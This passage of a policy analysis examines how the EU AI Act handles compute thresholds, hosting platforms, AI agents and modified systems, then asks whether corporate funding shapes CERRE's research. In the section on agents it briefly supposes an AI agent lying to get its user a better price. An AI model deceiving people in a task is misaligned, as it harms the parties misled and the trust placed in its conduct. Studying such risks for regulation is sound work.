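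Ojanen goes further in defending the Act's departures from neutrality. He finds that the special rules for GPAI models made the law more future-proof, because a law built only around particular uses would have missed much of the risk from general models. This is a good argument for regulating GPAI models separately, but it does not show that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or any measure of compute, is the right way to divide them.

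### Platforms and agents that the Act barely covers

Many developers get models through hosting platforms. When Meyers and colleagues wrote, Google's platform offered more than 130 models and Microsoft's more than 1,700. The AI Act gives these platforms no clear role. Its rules for distributors cover AI systems, but the platforms mostly distribute models, and a platform that hosts someone else's model cannot fulfil many of a model provider's duties. It may still be well placed to warn customers about a dangerous flaw. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, suggest using the platforms to pass on such warnings. They would not regulate a simple repository in the same way as a commercial service.

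AI agents also fit the Act poorly because the same agent might sort job applications and then negotiate a purchase, moving in and out of high-risk uses. Accuracy is hard to define when a task has no single correct result. For example, an agent might get its user a better price by lying. Much of the risk depends on the goals and permissions that the deployer (the organisation using the agent) sets, but the Act puts most duties on the provider. Meyers and colleagues expect supervised trials, monitoring after release and incident reports to matter more for agents than checks before sale.

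Incident reporting has a large gap, however. A GPAI provider below the systemic-risk threshold has no specific duty to report a serious incident, even if someone dies. Nor must it tell other companies that use the same model. Meyers and colleagues want "accountability across the value chain", meaning that everyone who supplies, builds or uses an AI system should share the information others need to meet their duties and resolve incidents. They make five recommendations:

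1. Legislators should set general principles for cooperation instead of fixing every company's role.
2. The AI Office should give more guidance on general-purpose systems, after watching how well contracts and market incentives control their risks.
3. Industry should create a shared system for reporting incidents, as aviation has.
4. The AI Office should clarify what suppliers to high-risk systems must do.
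5. The AI Office should reconsider the compute thresholds.

The second recommendation depends heavily on the third because regulators cannot tell whether contracts and markets are controlling risks unless they hear about failures. Companies have reasons to keep them quiet. Meyers and colleagues would let the Commission step in if industry does not act, but they set no deadline.

### When a changed system gets new duties

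Companies often alter AI systems after buying them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses the tool to assess current staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos. These changes probably amount to a "substantial modification", which is one that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If so, the tool needs a new assessment, and the retailer takes on the duties of a provider.

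Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on last year's applications, which could shift its results between demographic groups, or the seller might switch to a newer underlying model. Whether such a change counts depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment, so providers have an incentive to write it broadly.

Risks can also arise when systems interact. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm levels on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its score as planned, that update is probably not a substantial modification. It may still make the ward alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

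General-purpose assistants have no original assessment to serve as a baseline. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff only ask the assistant to summarise and compare CVs. If so, many ordinary employers would be providers.

Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish criteria and examples of changes that do and do not count, drawing on existing guidance for medical software. Routine updates would normally stay outside the rules. The AI Office could require a periodic check of the combined effect of small changes, to stop a provider from using them to transform a system gradually. Schnurr offers this only as an option because it would create extra work, but without it providers could easily exploit the exemption for routine updates.

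### Passing information along the value chain

A company that sells a high-risk AI system often needs information that only its suppliers have, such as how a model performs on different groups of people. Article 25(4) of the AI Act therefore requires a written agreement with each supplier, apart from most open-source ones. An AI agent may use several models and outside web services while it runs, so its provider may not know who all the suppliers are.

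Schnurr proposes that companies get information from the suppliers they already have contracts with. The seller of a hiring tool would ask the company that supplied its AI assistant, and that company would ask the developer of the underlying model. Suppliers would publish general information, share more sensitive details in confidence, and give the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. That last option would need further guidance, because the Act says suppliers owe the information to the provider.

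This is more practical than separate agreements with everyone, but each link depends on the one before. Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses unless they knew of and accepted them. The model developer in the example might then owe the hiring company nothing under that article, even if the developer's model caused the problem. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about these earlier links and asks for guidance on them. His proposal is still narrower than the accountability across the whole chain that he, Meyers and Larouche had called for seven months earlier.

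He has also become more accepting of simple thresholds, at least for information duties. Where they apply broadly enough, he writes, "even imprecise proxies may be preferable to open-ended uncertainty". The Commission similarly defends its compute threshold for GPAI models as an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one for now.

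## Does corporate funding shape CERRE's work?

Amazon and Microsoft supported CERRE's paper criticising the AI Act's compute thresholds, and Amazon, Apple and Google supported its latest book on the DMA. Campaigners who track lobbying argue that readers cannot easily see such ties, that funding determines which questions get studied, and that sponsors influence the conclusions. Most of their evidence concerns think tanks in general rather than CERRE.

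### What the watchdogs found

The most detailed study is *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), published by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. It mapped 612 companies and associations that lobby the EU on digital policy. Eight of the ten digital companies that spent the most on lobbying had declared ties to CERRE, which put it among the four think tanks with the most ties to those companies.

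They nevertheless called CERRE's January 2021 assessment of the DMA proposal "rather balanced", and accepted that it might have no direct link to the companies' agenda. Their judgement is somewhat more credible because both groups wanted a tougher law than the Commission had proposed, including powers to break up the largest companies. They were much harsher about the European Centre for International Political Economy, whose Google-sponsored report put the cost of the new rules at about €85 billion before the Commission published them.

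Their worry about CERRE was that funding can subtly affect how a think tank covers legislation over time. They gave no evidence that this had happened at CERRE, and their method, which relied on the EU's Transparency Register, could not have found any. An entry in the register shows that a tie exists, but not whether it affected anyone's research. Companies write their own entries, officials make few checks, and some ties are left out. Six companies had not declared their links to another think tank, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, although it listed them among its members and project participants.

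The same groups returned to the subject after March 2024, when the Commission held public workshops on how gatekeepers were complying with the DMA. This time they worked with SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies. For *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank obtained the workshop registration list and looked for organisations with ties to a gatekeeper. They found that about one in five participants had such ties. Adding the gatekeepers' own staff brought the figure to 26%.

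They reported that CERRE received funding from all six gatekeepers covered by the workshops and made seven of the nearly 4,000 registrations. One person could register for several workshops, so the seven may represent only two or three people. A registration also doesn't show whether the person spoke.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published the research with a more damaging claim, that nobody from a think tank had disclosed a tie to a gatekeeper when registering. SOMO's version now opens with a correction: the Commission had left most affiliations out of the documents it released, and many registrants had disclosed theirs. The claim about think tanks still appears further down, but it rests on those incomplete documents, so it is not good evidence that CERRE's staff hid anything.

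SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* traces how arguments against the DMA and the AI Act spread through trade associations, consultancies and think tanks that technology companies fund. It draws on interviews, published reports and a leaked memo in which Google planned to mobilise academics and think tanks to "reset the political narrative". The memo is good evidence of what Google wanted from academics and think tanks, but the study does not mention CERRE. Bank and Vranken are also among the people interviewed, so the study is not fully independent of the earlier research.

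### Can readers see the ties?

Silva and Bank wrote in *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* (Social Europe, 2021) that companies' funding links to think tanks and other groups are "often not disclosed". This criticism applies only weakly to CERRE, which publishes its list of members online and has a policy of listing the supporting organisations in every project publication.

The disclosure still has gaps. CERRE's reports name organisations but not the amounts they paid, and the standard phrase "support and/or input" does not distinguish organisations that paid from those that only took part. In its 2021 policy, CERRE promised an overview of funding in its annual report. The current policy omits that promise and gives only the share of revenue that comes from fees.

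A university post doesn't guarantee independence from the industry, so readers also need to know about the professors' own ties. Silva and Bank cite a *New Statesman* investigation which found that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had spent tens of millions of euros on European academic institutes in six years, and that this funding was disclosed inconsistently.

CERRE began requiring its academics to declare conflicts of interest on 1 October 2021, about a month after Bank and colleagues published their study. The timing fits a response to the criticism, but no causal link is known. The policy does not specify who decides when a report needs a disclosure statement.

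### Who chooses the questions?

A think tank can disclose all its funding and still study mainly what its funders find interesting. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that technology companies support, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money. SOMO replied that researchers may sincerely believe their analysis, but that companies fund them because the analysis will mostly support the companies' positions.

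If this is true of CERRE, sponsors can shape its work by paying for projects whose questions suit them, without changing the text of any paper.

CERRE replies that its leadership has the final say and that its varied membership prevents any one member from controlling the work. These safeguards do little when several companies share a preference. For example, gatekeepers might all prefer a study of the DMA's compliance costs to one of tougher penalties.

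De Streel (2025), CERRE's academic director, pointed out in *Preparing the Evaluation of the DMA* that the consultants who help the Commission evaluate its laws are not always entirely independent, because they regularly bid for new contracts with it. CERRE is in much the same position with its sponsors, whose support it has to win project by project.

I think this is the most serious of the three charges. It is also the hardest to test, because outsiders would need to know which proposed projects CERRE turned down.

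### Do sponsors influence the conclusions?

None of these watchdog studies contains evidence that a sponsor changed a CERRE report. *Is Big Tech Lobbying You?*, by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, warned members of the European Parliament that think tanks' reports "may be influenced by Big Tech interests", but it did not name CERRE or give an example of an altered report.

CERRE responds to concerns about corporate influence by pointing to its authors' right to reject sponsors' comments and the mix of interests on its steering committees. One way to test this is to look for recommendations that go against the interests of a report's own sponsors.

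| Report | Organisations listed | Could cost a sponsor | Could help a sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act neutrality paper (2025) | Amazon, Microsoft, TCS; Belgium's telecoms regulator | Model-hosting platforms pass on risk warnings | Reconsider compute thresholds |
| DMA evaluation paper (2025) | Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft; four other companies; four regulators | Allow for benefits that appear late | Count side effects such as lost innovation |
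| *DMA@2* (2026) | Amazon, Apple, Google; DuckDuckGo, Mozilla, Qualcomm; Dutch, French and Greek regulators | Make gatekeepers report specified data | Urge courts to be cautious with injunctions |

*DMA@2* has the clearest examples of recommendations that would burden gatekeepers. De Streel and colleagues call for compulsory data reporting and want to stop gatekeepers from using security as an excuse to keep rivals out. They also criticise studies commissioned by CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google. They note that users in one survey for CCIA could apparently give only negative answers about their experience of online services.

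However, other sponsors of the book would gain from these proposals. DuckDuckGo and Mozilla compete with Google in search and browsers, so they would benefit from better data on whether users take up alternatives. When sponsors have opposing interests, almost any recommendation hurts one of them and helps another. A recommendation that hurts one sponsor therefore shows that no single sponsor got everything it wanted, but it doesn't show that the book was fully independent of its sponsors.

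Other parts of *DMA@2* suit the gatekeepers. It advises national courts to be cautious about injunctions (orders to do something or stop doing it) because the DMA lets gatekeepers design their own way of complying. It also opposes making social networks interoperate, a position that helps Meta. Meta is not on the book's list of supporters, but Silva and colleagues counted it among CERRE's funders in 2024. A project's list of sponsors can therefore leave out a company that funds CERRE and has a stake in the result.

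The DMA evaluation paper is more mixed. De Streel wants the Commission to count side effects such as weaker security, worse user experience and products not launched in the EU. Gatekeepers and their allies make similar complaints about the law. He also thinks the Commission may have substantially underestimated the DMA's direct costs, which it put at no more than €50.9 million.

However, he warns against judging the law before its benefits have had time to appear, and accepts that they may still be much larger than the costs. His main proposal is that an independent body, such as the European Court of Auditors, evaluate the law before the Commission does. This would be awkward for the Commission but would do the sponsors little harm.

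The AI Act paper is the hardest test of CERRE's independence from its funders, because Amazon and Microsoft both run model-hosting platforms and so have similar interests. Regulators do not sponsor projects, so those two companies and TCS, an IT services company, presumably funded this one.

Meyers and colleagues write that hosting platforms "could be pivotal for risk monitoring and information sharing", which might lead to new duties for both companies. They also say a platform could favour its operator's own models, but they leave that question to later research and would let industry act before the Commission does. These positions would burden the companies only mildly. Meyers and Bourreau's support for the ban on cloud egress fees is better evidence of independence, because the ban would cost two of their backers revenue, though it was already law.

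This kind of comparison cannot detect topics that sponsors kept out of the work programme or passages that authors softened after reading a sponsor's comments. Only the drafts and comments would reveal such changes, and CERRE's policy does not commit it to publishing them. A list of names also does not show how much each member paid. The nine organisations behind *DMA@2* look balanced, but if one company paid most of the bill, CERRE would have more reason to keep that company happy.

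### Google's argument against compute thresholds

Of the recommendations, the call to reconsider compute thresholds looks most like industry lobbying. Google opposed such thresholds in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, in October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Google argued that two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ greatly in safety if only one developer had checked its data and tested the model carefully. It also warned that a threshold would miss dangerous small models.

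Meyers and colleagues share the concern about small models. Like Google, they would rather judge a model directly than by the compute used to train it. Their other proposals differ from Google's:

- **User numbers.** Meyers and colleagues suggest them as a possible alternative to compute. Google rejected them too, partly because a model with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors.
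- **Who sets the tests.** Google wanted voluntary codes to settle how to evaluate the most advanced models. Meyers and colleagues expect the AI Office, a public authority, to develop better ways of classifying them.
- **Scope of the rules.** Google wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. Meyers and colleagues work within the Act's separate rules for GPAI models and point to the gap in incident reporting.

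Google belongs to CERRE but is not among the listed supporters of the AI Act paper. Even if Google had supported it and the two papers agreed on every point, this would not prove influence, because anyone following the technology could see that developers were making capable small models from large ones. Even Heim and Koessler accept that compute thresholds could become less useful.

An author with no corporate sponsor could therefore reach the same conclusion as one under pressure from a sponsor, so the conclusion alone does not show whether a sponsor influenced it. Stronger evidence would be an author changing position after gaining a sponsor, or a draft changing after a sponsor objected to it. The watchdogs' studies document neither at CERRE.
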